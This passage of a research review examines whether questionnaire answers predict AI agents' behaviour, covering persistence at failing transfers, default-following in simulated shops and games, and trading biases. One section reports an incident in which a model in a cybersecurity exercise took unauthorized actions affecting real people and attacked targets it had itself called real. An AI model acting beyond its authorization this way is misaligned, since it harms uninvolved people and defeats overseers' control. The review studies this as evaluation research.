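In a smaller experiment, Betley and colleagues measured persistence. They asked an agent to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, but every attempt failed with an error message. They counted the agent's attempts before it gave up, excluding runs in which it refused to send the money, and separately asked it how much it would like a donation to go to that recipient. Agents tended to make more attempts for recipients they said they favored, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

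These figures are uncertain because each comes from only about 16 recipients. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.18 to 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from −0.10 to 0.76 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment is still valuable because it compares a questionnaire answer with repeated tool calls, which few studies do.

It also found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were most persistent when they could choose the recipient, even though the researchers had also tested the chosen recipients directly. Making the choice seems to have increased their persistence beyond the effect of liking the recipient. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern. If the effect extends to owning assets, some agents may be more reluctant to part with shares they picked than with shares they received, and a vignette about an inheritance would not measure that difference.

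Another of their experiments shows that an agent's choices can go against its model's stated opinion. Coding agents had to pick the best of four answers in a spreadsheet. The same model had written all four, but the labels attributed them to different models. On a set of everyday questions, an agent running GPT-5.4 picked answers labeled GPT-4o more often than answers labeled Claude Opus 3. When asked directly, GPT-5.4 rated Claude Opus 3 as slightly better at answering those questions. Telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the label bias in an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 but not in the GPT-5.4 agent.

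### Whether the type of behavior explains the disagreement

Zhou and Ackerman found that models' preferences didn't affect the quality of their work, while Betley and colleagues found that preferences affected choices and persistence. Perhaps a stated preference predicts what a model chooses, predicts less well how long it persists, and hardly predicts the quality of its work. The results so far fit this idea loosely.

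| Behavior | Link with stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Refusals to give that advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Supposedly random picks, no tool | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Repeated attempts at a failing transfer | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | Positive in two of five models, under 1 percentage point |
| Quality of writing | Preferred side won 51.2%, against 50% by chance |
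| Success on tasks with tools | No detectable difference |

The pattern is less neat than it looks in the table, because a correlation measures how consistent a link is, not how large. Across the 72 entities, Model C's accuracy on the reading questions correlated with its preferences at 0.64, higher than any of the correlations for persistence, but accuracy differed by only 0.6 points. With thousands of questions per entity, even a tiny effect can produce a high correlation. The writing experiment had a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily have missed an effect that small. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other on quality. Preferences may have a slight effect that is too small to matter to most users.

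Two other results don't fit a simple division by type of behavior. Refusals followed preferences closely when users asked for advice, but not when they asked reading questions. And the correlation for random picks fell from 0.82 to 0.13 when GPT-5.5 had a coin, even though the behavior was a choice in both cases.

The amount of freedom the model has in each situation explains these results better. A request for subjective advice leaves the answer almost entirely to the model, and an agent whose transfer keeps failing must decide for itself when to stop. By contrast, a reading question has one correct answer, and a coin flip determines the choice. Comparing the clock with the coin gives the best evidence for this explanation, because only the tool changed while the models, activities and ratings stayed the same. The other comparisons involve tasks or studies that differ in many ways, including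 the models, the reasoning settings and how closely the stated question resembled the behavior.

Keeping or selling an asset is a choice, so a questionnaire about it should be more likely to predict an agent's behavior than one meant to predict the quality of the agent's work. But this depends on the agent's instructions. An agent told to keep 60% of a portfolio in stocks and rebalance every month has little room to show a bias, while one told to manage the portfolio sensibly has a lot. The questionnaire could therefore predict the second agent's behavior well and the first agent's poorly, even if the same model ran both.

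All these studies also measured how much a model prefers an option, but not how much that preference grows when the option is the status quo. A model could show the same preference for bonds in a questionnaire and when managing an account, but not the same status quo bias. The transfer experiment suggests a way to test this. A researcher could make an agent's sell orders fail and count how often it retries, once when the shares were in the account from the start and once when the agent had to choose what to hold. The researcher could then use a vignette to ask the same model how hard it would try in each case.

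### An answer and an action in the same scenario

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise when the model acted against real people uninvolved in the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model's unauthorized actions affected real people or organizations. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

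In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the exercise in simulation, where they let the model act and also asked it directly what the exercise allowed. Mythos 5 frequently carried out an attack in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

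The model may have judged the situation differently when it acted. During the exercise, it frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, for reasons the researchers considered invalid. A direct question about harm draws attention to whether the people are real, while an agent absorbed in a task may quickly and wrongly conclude that they are not. Or the model may already have been inclined to act and found a justification afterward, as the models with the clock chose a rule after seeing the time. In either case, its answer about harm did not predict its behavior.

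The same problem could affect a bias questionnaire, although this was one unusual scenario and willingness to harm someone is very different from reluctance to sell shares. An agent has to work out facts that a vignette states, such as the fees and who owns the shares, and it may resolve doubts in favor of what it was already inclined to do. Researchers could test for this by recording what the agent concluded about fees, prices and its own authority, and writing those conclusions into a new vignette. If the model's answer now matches what the agent did, the original vignette probably failed to predict the agent's behavior because it described a different situation from the one the agent believed it was in. If the answer still differs, the agent's beliefs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

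## Preselected options in interfaces that agents operate

Websites often preselect an option for the visitor. A shopping agent can accept this default by doing nothing, so defaults provide the most direct evidence on whether agents favor what is already in place. In a simulated grocery shop, agents kept most of the preselected products. Models also followed defaults in text-only games, but changing one sentence sometimes stopped them from doing so.

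### A shop with the groceries already selected

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) built an online grocery shop and had agents buy ingredients for a meal with the user's friends. The shop offered two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes, bread and coffee, and the user asked the agent to select the one it preferred in each. The agents read the pages and clicked through them in a browser. They could revise their selections on a summary page, and the researchers counted only confirmed choices.

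Each agent saw one of three versions of the shop. In the control version, every category started empty, and in the default version, one product in each category was already selected. In the third version, one product in each category carried a note that it had the highest customer satisfaction. In each version, the target was one set of six products for half the agents and the other set for the rest, so any preference for particular products canceled out. Agents that ignored the preselection would therefore keep the preselected product 50% of the time.

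The researchers tested a flagship model and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with reasoning either off or set to high. They ran 100 agents for every combination of model, shop version and reasoning setting, or 3,600 agents in total. At six products each, the agents made 21,600 choices.

Agents kept the preselected product about 92% of the time with reasoning off and about 86% of the time with high reasoning effort. The table shows the estimates for each model.

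| Model | Reasoning off | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |

Making a product the default multiplied the odds that an agent chose it by 8.7, averaged over the two reasoning settings. Odds are the probability of choosing something divided by the probability of not choosing it, so this increase would raise a 50% probability to about 90%. The paper's discussion describes the effect as a roughly ninefold increase in likelihood, but only the odds rose that much.

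It is less clear how often the agents gave up a product they would have preferred. If an agent had a favorite in every pair, half of the preselected products would be ones it liked less, and it would have to keep at least 84% of those to keep 92% of all preselected products. If it had no favorites, keeping the default did not make the user worse off.

Another shopping experiment suggests that agents are easier to influence when products are alike. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent sees them, to add promotional lines such as "This product is a best seller!" GPT-5 chose a product with such a line 13 percentage points more often in ordinary pairs, and 53 points more often when the two products had the same rating and price. People shown the ordinary pairs shifted by about 10 points. The experiment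 had no preselected options, so it is only indirect evidence about defaults. But if defaults also matter most between similar products, the 92% grocery result is less worrying than it sounds.

Halimeh and colleagues adapted their shop from a 2021 experiment in which Ingendahl and colleagues found that both the default and information about other customers influenced people's choices. People who enjoy effortful thinking were less susceptible to the default, but the link was weak and inconsistent. Halimeh and colleagues report that agents responded more strongly than those people did, though they don't show the two groups' percentages side by side. They also compare reasoning in models with the human tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, but the comparison is loose because a reasoning setting changes how one model works, whereas the human trait varies between people.

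### One model accounts for most of the effect of reasoning

High reasoning effort removed the default effect in Gemini 3.5 Flash, weakened it in GPT-5.4 and, to a lesser extent, in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and had little or no measurable effect in the other three models. The pooled figures of 92% and 86% describe a typical agent. A simple average of the six models falls further, from 90% to 81%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for about two-thirds of that drop. Without it, the average falls from 92% to 88%.

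The reasoning setting may have affected some models more than others. To check it, the researchers had the models count letters in real words such as "raspberry" and invented ones such as "waspbewwy". Accuracy rose from 80% with reasoning off to 99% with it on. But the two Claude models were right every time at both settings, because they usually spelled the words out in their visible answers even with reasoning off. They may have worked through the shopping choices in the same way, so the small changes in their choices don't show that reasoning has no effect on how models respond to defaults.

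This can't explain the other differences. GPT-5.4-mini improved the most at counting letters, from 33% to 96%, but kept almost as many defaults as before. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved only from 98.6% to 100%, but its default following fell the most. A model's gain from reasoning on one task therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether reasoning will make it follow defaults less.

High reasoning effort had the opposite effect on the customer satisfaction note, raising the rate at which agents followed it from 96% with reasoning off to 98%. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes what an agent is susceptible to without making it less susceptible overall. However, a satisfaction rating is information about quality, so an agent that gives it more weight after reasoning may be choosing better.

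### A default that was worth accepting

Defaults can also be good advice. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) had 14 models play a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. A table shows how many points each prize is worth but hides how many of each prize a basket holds. The player earns the value of the chosen basket, minus 2 points for each hidden number they uncover.

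Half the games began by offering the player a default basket, which was always the one with the most prizes in total. The player could accept it immediately or decline and play as usual. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini always chose it when it was offered. Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

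Accepting every default was a good policy in this game. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, the models that always took the default averaged about 180 points. People averaged 175 when offered a default and 161 when not, and no model in the later study averaged more than 167 without one. A high acceptance rate in this game therefore isn't evidence of a mistake. The researchers object that these models accept defaults indiscriminately and so would accept a bad one too, which is a fair concern about other interfaces. The grocery shop is a cleaner test of bias because its preselections carried no information about quality.

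Models followed the default less often here too when they used more reasoning effort. GPT-5 chose the default basket 99% of the time at minimal effort. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all chose it less often than people did. Given how much the default earned, choosing it less often isn't clearly an improvement. For GPT-5, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort in the games with defaults, and medium effort cost about 100 times as much.

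### How one sentence changes the pull of a default

Measuring default following with a written question would be easier than building and running a shop. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) uses written questions about two games. In the extraction game, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token is worth less as the group takes more. In the contribution game, four players each give between 0 and 30 units to a common fund, and everyone loses most of their remaining money if the total falls short of 60.

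Each of these games was a single text exchange in which the model read the rules and replied with a number. The researchers turned reasoning off in the GPT models and told every model to answer without explanation. In some prompts, a pre-filled number and a sentence about it came after the rules. Researchers can read the probability of each answer directly from all seven models, so they don't have to estimate it from many repeated runs.

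The researchers define net pull as the probability that a model gives the default value when it is pre-filled minus the probability that it gives the same value when the prompt contains no default. If a model answers 18 with probability 0.10 when there is no default and 0.70 when 18 is pre-filled, the net pull is 0.60. If a reworded sentence lowers the 0.70 to 0.15, the net pull falls to 0.05.

Net pull can also be low because the model would usually have chosen the default option anyway. If a model already answers 18 with probability 0.95, a default of 18 can't have a net pull above 0.05. In the grocery shop, where chance is 50%, the maximum is 0.50, and the 92% result corresponds to 0.42. The same net pull in a game with 31 possible answers would be much weaker relative to the maximum.

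Montero-Porras and colleagues tried four sentences after the pre-filled number. The table gives the average net pull for each, with 26 as the example.

| Sentence | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
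| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

All four sentences tell the model that it may choose another number, but the third produced the weakest pull in both games. The choice of sentence could change a single model's answers greatly. With 18 pre-filled in the extraction game, Llama 3.3 answered 18 with probability 0.99 after the first sentence and 0.00 after the third. With 26 pre-filled, GPT-5.4 answered 26 with probability 0.27 after the first sentence and 0.88 after the second. The probability without a default is the same in each comparison, so the net pull changed by the same amount.

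Wording and model both appear to matter, and the same sentence appears to affect different models differently. The researchers conclude that wording matters more than which model is tested, but their averages don't clearly support this. After the first sentence, the models' average net pull in the contribution game ranged from 0.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.97 for Llama 3.3, a much wider range than the one between the four sentences.

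How models rank can depend heavily on which sentence the prompt uses. When the seven models are ranked by their average net pull in the extraction game, the "pre-filled" and "system suggests" sentences give nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the "pre-selected" and "system suggests" sentences give almost unrelated orders (−0.14). The model least swayed by defaults is Qwen3.5 9B with the first sentence and GPT-5.4 with the fourth.

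The pull was weaker when the models could answer only 0, 15 or 30. It was stronger for numbers that a model would not otherwise have favored. In the extraction game, after the first sentence, it averaged 0.58 for those numbers and 0.25 for the number each model already favored. Part of that difference follows from the definition, since a number that is already likely has less room to gain.

Models were not always easier to influence than people. In an earlier experiment with the extraction game, a default of 23 moved people's average first-round answer 63% of the way toward it, and a default of 11 moved it 44% of the way. For the models, the figures were 59% and 110%, so they overshot the lower default. The effect on people faded in later rounds. The models played only one round, so their results can't show whether the effect would also fade in an agent that met the same default repeatedly.

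### Fewer steps, a recommendation or inertia

An agent might keep a default because keeping it takes fewer steps, because it treats the default as a recommendation, or because it tends to leave things as they are. The difference matters for prediction because a status quo questionnaire is meant to measure only the last of these.

Models don't follow defaults only to save steps. Keeping a product in the grocery shop saved a click, but in the text games answering 18 took no more work than answering 26, and the models still followed the defaults. Saving steps may still add to the effect in a browser. In ABxLab, each agent had two products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. When ratings and prices were the same, 12 of the 17 models significantly favored the product they viewed second. An agent that has just read the second page can add that product to the cart without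 switching tabs, so saving a step would produce this result, but so would giving more weight to the page it read last. The prompt also told agents to avoid unnecessary actions, which may have encouraged shortcuts.

The basket game offers some support for the recommendation explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every default at the start unless its prompt included examples of human play, yet it ended up with the default basket in about 90% of the games that offered one. After declining, it had to take further steps to choose any basket, so it seems to have treated the default as a recommendation. In the grocery shop, the user also told agents to follow the website's instructions carefully, which may have led some of them to treat the page's preselected options as guidance.

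Other results fit this explanation less well. If models follow a default because they take it as advice, a sentence beginning "The system suggests" should make them follow it more often. In the extraction game, that sentence had no more effect than one calling the value pre-filled, and in the contribution game it had less effect than both the "pre-selected" and "pre-filled" sentences. Gemini 3.5 Flash also treated defaults and recommendations differently when it reasoned. The estimates imply that reasoning reduced its default following to chance, but that it chose the product with the satisfaction note about 98% of the time at both reasoning settings. With reasoning off, it may have mistaken the preselection for advice, or it may not have considered the alternative.

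Researchers could test whether agents take defaults as advice by adapting an instruction from the ABxLab experiments. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user doesn't trust experts' recommendations, the promotional lines lost nearly all their influence. If agents do take defaults as advice, telling them that the user distrusts the shop's suggestions should likewise make them follow defaults less often.

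The evidence for inertia is mixed. In the text games, every prompt with a default stated the model's current number in the same words, such as "Your extraction this round: 26." If models simply tended to leave that number alone, or to repeat any number in the prompt, the default would have a similar pull whichever sentence came next. Llama 3.3's fall from 0.99 to 0.00 does not fit either tendency.

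The basket game tested inertia more directly, because it sometimes suggested another basket after the player had picked one. The new basket was random, but the game uncovered one of its best cells for free. People switched to it 25% of the time. Many models switched 42% to 77% of the time, so they did not show strong inertia. o3 Mini switched only 7% of the time. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning switched 13% of the time, although it accepted 64% of the suggestions made before it had picked a basket. This version of GPT-5 also took nearly every default, so inertia describes it better than it describes most of the other models.

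Different models may therefore follow defaults for different reasons, and none of these experiments separates the three explanations within one model. To separate them, the grocery shop could require a click to confirm every product, so that keeping and replacing a product take the same number of steps. It could also tell agents that the preselections were random, so that they have no reason to read them as advice. If agents still kept more than half of the preselected products, inertia would be the most likely cause.

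### Keeping a product is not the same as valuing it

Consider an agent that is buying coffee for a user on a page where one of two products is preselected. If the agent keeps the preselected coffee, it hasn't shown an endowment effect, because it never owned the coffee.

The default effect and the endowment effect also predict different answers to a question about price. Suppose an agent keeps whichever coffee is preselected but, when asked, would pay $5 for either one. The preselection changed its choice but not its valuation, which is a default effect without an endowment effect. An agent with an endowment effect would name a higher price for a coffee it already owned, even if asked to compare the two coffees.

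A questionnaire on the endowment effect could therefore mispredict whether a model keeps preselected options. The small models in *Sparks of Rationality* showed the reverse of the endowment effect, but they might still keep nearly every product a shop preselects.

### Comparing the shop with questionnaires

None of these studies tested the same models on both a status quo questionnaire and an interface with defaults. Some models appear in more than one study, which allows rough comparisons, but the studies differ in their tasks, wording and reasoning settings.

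The budget question that Horton and colleagues used showed a bias in the same direction as the shop, while the business scenarios from Malberg and colleagues showed the opposite bias. The effect was smaller in the budget question, where the status quo label multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by at most about 2.5, compared with 8.7 for the default in the shop. But the budget question used older models, and it marked the status quo with a label in a paragraph rather than a selected button.

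One pair of models offers suggestive evidence on whether the questionnaire predicts which models are more biased as agents. In the budget question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed much more status quo bias than GPT-4o. In the basket game, GPT-4o took the default every time, while Cherep and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took it about 90% of the time. The questionnaire therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, but with only two models, an uninformative questionnaire would do so half the time.

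GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini can be compared more closely because researchers tested both in the text games and in the grocery shop, with reasoning off. GPT-5.4-mini had the higher average net pull in both games with all four sentences, and it kept slightly more of the preselected groceries (89% against 84%). The games' results therefore predicted which model would keep more defaults, but not reliably how strong the effect would be. GPT-5.4's average net pull in the contribution game was only 0.04 after the "pre-selected" sentence, so a developer who ran only that test would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.4 ignores defaults.

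We also don't know whether a questionnaire would detect the effect of reasoning, since reasoning was off in the text games. A questionnaire matched to the grocery shop would be a good test. Researchers could describe the same pairs of products in writing, say which one is already in the basket, and include a neutral version in which neither is. They could run all six models at both reasoning settings. If the questionnaire predicts what agents do, Gemini 3.5 Flash should show a strong bias with reasoning off and almost none with it on, while GPT-5.4-mini should hardly change.

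## Agents that hold and trade assets over many rounds

A trading agent holds assets from round to round and repeatedly decides whether to sell them, often with a record of what it paid, whereas a shopping agent picks each product once and owns none of them beforehand. In a simulated market with 14 models, agents were slightly more likely to sell assets that had gained value than assets that had lost value, the opposite of what models did in two of the questionnaires. But models' responses to some one-shot prompts match the market result, so the difference isn't simply between questionnaires and agents. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether agents are reluctant to part with whatever they hold.

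### Keeping losers and keeping everything

Suppose an agent bought one share in Company A and one in Company B for $100 each. A now trades at $120 and B at $80, and the agent has no reason to expect one to do better than the other. The table gives made-up probabilities that the agent sells each share in a given month.

| Agent | Sells A, which has gained | Sells B, which has lost |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 30% | 30% |
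| Endowment effect | 15% | 15% |
| Disposition effect | 40% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 10% |

The endowment effect makes the agent less likely to sell anything it owns. The disposition effect makes it less likely to sell assets that are worth less than it paid than those that are worth more, so an agent with only that bias can sell as much overall as an unbiased one. Taxes aside, the $100 the agent paid should not influence whether it sells, because the purchase price does not affect what the shares will earn next.

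Researchers can detect a disposition effect by comparing how readily an agent sells the winners and losers it holds. To detect an endowment effect, they need to know what the agent would do if it didn't own the shares.

### A market with 14 models

Shumiao Ouyang and Pengfei Sui built markets of trading agents for *Dissecting AI Trading*. Some markets had 20 agents running on one model, and others had 24 agents split evenly between two models. After three practice rounds, the agents traded for 20 rounds.

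Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 units, with equal probability. After the last round, the experimenters bought back every share for 14 units. A share was worth 14 units throughout because the average dividend of 0.7 equals 5% interest on 14 units of cash. The experimenters stated this in the agents' instructions.

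In every round, an agent read the recent prices, its holdings, its recent trades and the notes it had written in the round before. It forecast the price for that round and for 2, 5 and 10 rounds ahead, and submitted its orders. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus. The software then set the price so that as many shares as possible would be traded. Agents could not borrow money or sell shares they didn't have.

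Ouyang and Sui tested for a disposition effect by estimating how much having a gain raised the probability that an agent was a net seller in a given round. An agent was a net seller if it tried to sell more shares than it tried to buy, and it had a gain if the previous round's price was above the average price it had paid. The agents had received their first four shares for free, so the researchers set the purchase price of those shares at 14.

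| Differences the estimate accounts for | Increase in net selling |
|---|---|
| Between agents | 5.0 points |
| Between agents, rounds and simulations | 3.9 points |
| Between agents, and in price forecasts | 1.6 points |
| Between agents, rounds and simulations, and in price forecasts | 3.3 points |

An agent may sell an asset that has gained value simply because it expects the price to fall, so its forecasts matter. With every control included, a gain still raised net selling by 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 5.0).

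A change of 3.3 points is modest, although the paper calls this disposition effect pronounced. If agents with losses were net sellers in 30% of rounds, agents with gains would be net sellers in 33.3%, a ratio of 1.11. The ratio would reach 1.6, the human benchmark that Yee and Sharma use, only if agents with losses were net sellers in 5.5% of rounds.

The estimate may also include selling that an unbiased agent would do. Cash earns 5%, while the average dividend is 3.5% of the share price when the price is 20 and 7% when it is 10. The two returns are equal at a price of 14, so an unbiased agent that expects the price to stay the same should sell above 14 and buy below it. Agents are also more likely to have gains when the price is high, and those that still have only their original shares have a gain exactly when the price is above 14. The regression controls for price forecasts but not for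 the current price. A cleaner test would compare agents in the same round of the same market, since they face the same price but may have paid different amounts for their shares.

Ouyang and Sui's estimate pools the models, so it can't support their claim that the bias persists across all of them. In the single-model markets for DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, the price almost always stayed at 14, so those agents rarely had a gain and contributed little to the result. A pooled estimate also can't show whether a questionnaire ranks the models correctly.

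An agent's notes predicted its trades much better than its gains did. The researchers scored the plans in each agent's notes as −1 for selling, 0 for neutral and 1 for buying. Each step up this scale was associated with a 20-percentage-point higher probability of net buying in the next round. The notes were still in the agent's context when it traded, so they may have primed the agent, as questionnaires did in the card game.

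### Why the market and the vignettes disagree

In the vignettes by Yee and Sharma, the models strongly preferred to sell losing assets, with disposition ratios far below the neutral value of 1. The exact ratios are unreliable because the results were inconsistent between the two halves of the data.

The contrast could be partly due to the choice of models, since only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini appear in both studies. But the same model can give opposite results in two one-shot prompts. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o that it had bought ten shares at 300 and asked it to buy or sell. It sold in 97 of 100 runs when the shares had risen to a record high, and in 10 of 100 when they had fallen to a record low. The ratio of sales after a gain to sales after a loss was therefore 9.7, compared with 0.06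 for GPT-4o in Yee and Sharma's vignettes.

In the one-shot test, GPT-4o sold winners far more readily than losers, even though it had bought nothing and saw the situation only once. This makes two other explanations less convincing: that agents become attached to a purchase price only when they have paid it themselves, and that the bias develops over many rounds. Buying an asset or holding it for longer might strengthen the bias, but the bias can appear without either.

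The studies may have measured different things. The models in Yee and Sharma's study forecast that price trends would continue, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.54 between past returns and forecasts. A model that forecasts further falls in a losing share has reason to sell it, even if it has a slight bias against realizing losses. Controlling for forecasts, as Ouyang and Sui did, would reveal such a bias. But their estimate was also positive without that control, at 3.9 points, so the control alone can't explain why the two studies' results differ.

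The question format may matter more. In the test by Malberg and colleagues, where models also preferred to sell losers, the model chooses which of two assets it owns to sell. One has risen by 10% to 50% and the other has fallen by an amount in the same range, and a second version swaps them. The market agents and Hashimoto's GPT-4o each had a single asset and could buy more of it. In that setting, buying after a fall and selling after a rise may only reflect a strategy of buying low and selling high, even though it looks like a disposition effect. A model choosing between two assets may instead base its choice on which company is doing better.

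Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation either, because *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models showed a disposition effect when asked which of two positions to sell. Instructions may also have affected the results. Yee and Sharma's baseline persona was a rational investor, and Ouyang and Sui told their agents to be rational and maximize profit. Hashimoto and colleagues instead told the model to behave as an investor and explain its emotions in as much detail as possible, which may have made it more likely to imitate a person.

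Researchers could narrow down the cause of the disagreement by copying an agent's account records into a one-shot prompt and changing only the purchase price. Suppose the current price is 14. Half the prompts would give the agent's purchase price as 12 and half as 16, with the same price history and notes. If the model sells more often when the purchase price is 12, that price must be the reason. Running the same comparison inside the market would show whether acting as an agent changes the result.

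### Several reference points

Whether an asset counts as a gain depends on what the model compares its price with. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of an investor who buys a stock at $300 that rises to $400 and then falls to $350. The investor has gained $50 relative to the purchase price but lost $50 relative to the peak.

One experiment varied the earlier peak while keeping the purchase price and the range of gains the same. GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 runs when the price was at its peak and in 85 when it had fallen from a higher one. The difference is unlikely to be chance, so the peak seems to have served as a second reference point. Qwen 2.5 7B sold about equally often, 86 and 87 times. With losses, however, Qwen sold 7 times at a record low and 20 times when the price had recovered from an earlier low, while GPT-4o's sales hardly changed (10 and 13).

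The researchers also simulated a market of 1,000 traders, in which up to five were agents running Llama 3.1 8B and the others followed fixed rules. The model decided whether to buy or sell, and a formula set the order price. In one simulation with five agents, the agents placed 2,023 buy orders and 2,049 sell orders overall, but 102 buy orders and 291 sell orders when the price was at a record high. As in the one-shot test, the researchers did not control for the agents' price forecasts, so the agents may have sold more at record highs because they predicted a fall.

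A vignette usually gives one reference point, such as "you bought this at $100 and it is now worth $85". An agent's records may contain many others, including earlier peaks, last week's price and the prices of trades it considered but didn't make. A questionnaire could therefore measure reactions to a purchase price accurately and still fail to predict when an agent sells, because the agent is comparing the current price with one of these other prices.

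### Rational prices and biased trades

An earlier experiment, *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show that models trade rationally. It used the same starting holdings, dividends and interest rate as Ouyang and Sui, but its markets ran for 30 rounds. The researchers ran three markets of 20 agents for each of six models, and 19 markets with people for comparison.

People produced large bubbles. The typical gap between their average price and the true value of 14 was about 21 units, measured as the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. The gap was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 also produced bubbles, with gaps of 4.2 and 5.1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the shares too low before correcting. The researchers concluded that markets of language models are generally much more rational than human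 ones.

This doesn't contradict a disposition effect, because the price depends on total supply and demand, whereas the disposition effect concerns which agents sell. Suppose the price is 14, and ten agents paid 12 for their shares while ten paid 16. If the agents are unbiased and each offers one share with a probability of 30%, they offer six shares on average. If they have a disposition effect, those with gains might each offer one with a probability of 40% and those with losses with a probability of 20%. They would still offer six shares on average (four plus two), so with the same demand and asking prices, the price need not change.

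Henning and colleagues measured prices and forecasts, but not the disposition effect, which is the tendency to sell winners more readily than losers. Markets where the price stays near 14 also provide little evidence about this effect, because most agents in them have neither a large gain nor a large loss.

Ouyang and Sui found some evidence that the disposition effect is only weakly linked to prices. They gave every agent in a market instructions designed to strengthen or weaken a tendency. Instructions to chase price trends made bubbles significantly larger, but instructions to show more or less of a disposition effect made no significant difference. Either the disposition effect has little influence on prices in this market, or the instructions did not change how the agents sold.

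The two market studies differ in their price results. In Ouyang and Sui's single-model markets, the typical error was 4.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.3 for GPT-4o, about six times as large as in the earlier study. The number of rounds, the prompts or the exact model versions could explain the difference. So could chance, since the earlier study ran only three markets per model. Whatever the cause, a result from one agent environment may not predict the same model's behavior in a very similar one, so a questionnaire that matched a model's behavior well in the first study could have failed to do so in the second.

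### A year of trading with a loss-averse personality

Developers can also try to give an agent a bias. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote personality descriptions for 32 agents, half of them loss-averse and half neutral about losses. They ran the experiment with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat. The agents traded five American stocks using daily data from 2024. Every ten trading days, each agent decided whether to switch between a trading style based on price patterns and one based on company accounts.

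The researchers expected loss-averse agents to keep their style after poor results. When an agent kept its style even though its return had fallen since the previous ten-day block, they scored that block by the size of the fall. Loss-averse agents scored higher than neutral agents in all four models. A randomly chosen loss-averse agent would outscore a randomly chosen neutral one 76% to 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

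This suggests that the instruction kept working over the year, but the personality description stayed in the agents' memory throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would stay loss-averse if it dropped out of context. The score is also unreliable because an agent whose returns swing widely can score higher without keeping its style more often, and a fall from a 5% gain to a 2% gain counts even though the agent lost nothing.

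Still, the result bears on whether a questionnaire can predict how an agent responds when its assigned personality changes. A loss-averse persona had changed GPT-4o-mini's answers about coin flips, and here a similar description changed the behavior of agents running the same model, unlike the earlier instruction to be agreeable. But Li and colleagues measured whether agents kept a trading style, which is closer to status quo bias than to a reluctance to sell losing shares. Their descriptions of three other tendencies, such as following the majority, each had a significant effect in at most one model, so developers can't assume that an agent will act out the personality they give it.

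### Trading agents outside the laboratory

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, analyzed two fleets of agents that users had configured. In the first, 3,505 accounts, all run by the same Qwen3 model, traded cryptocurrency with real money for 21 days. Of the 908 agents that bought on launch day, 82 still held their tokens when the researchers checked, and 89% of those holdings were at a loss.

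These agents' apparent reluctance to sell losing positions may not be a disposition effect, because the median account in this fleet ended with about half its money, so most tokens still held would probably have been at a loss anyway. To show a disposition effect, the researchers would have to compare the share of winning positions that agents sold with the share of losing positions they sold.

The second fleet traded contracts that track cryptocurrency prices, mostly with simulated money at live market prices. Its agents were not generally reluctant to sell. They held positions for a median of about two hours, much like human traders on the same exchange.

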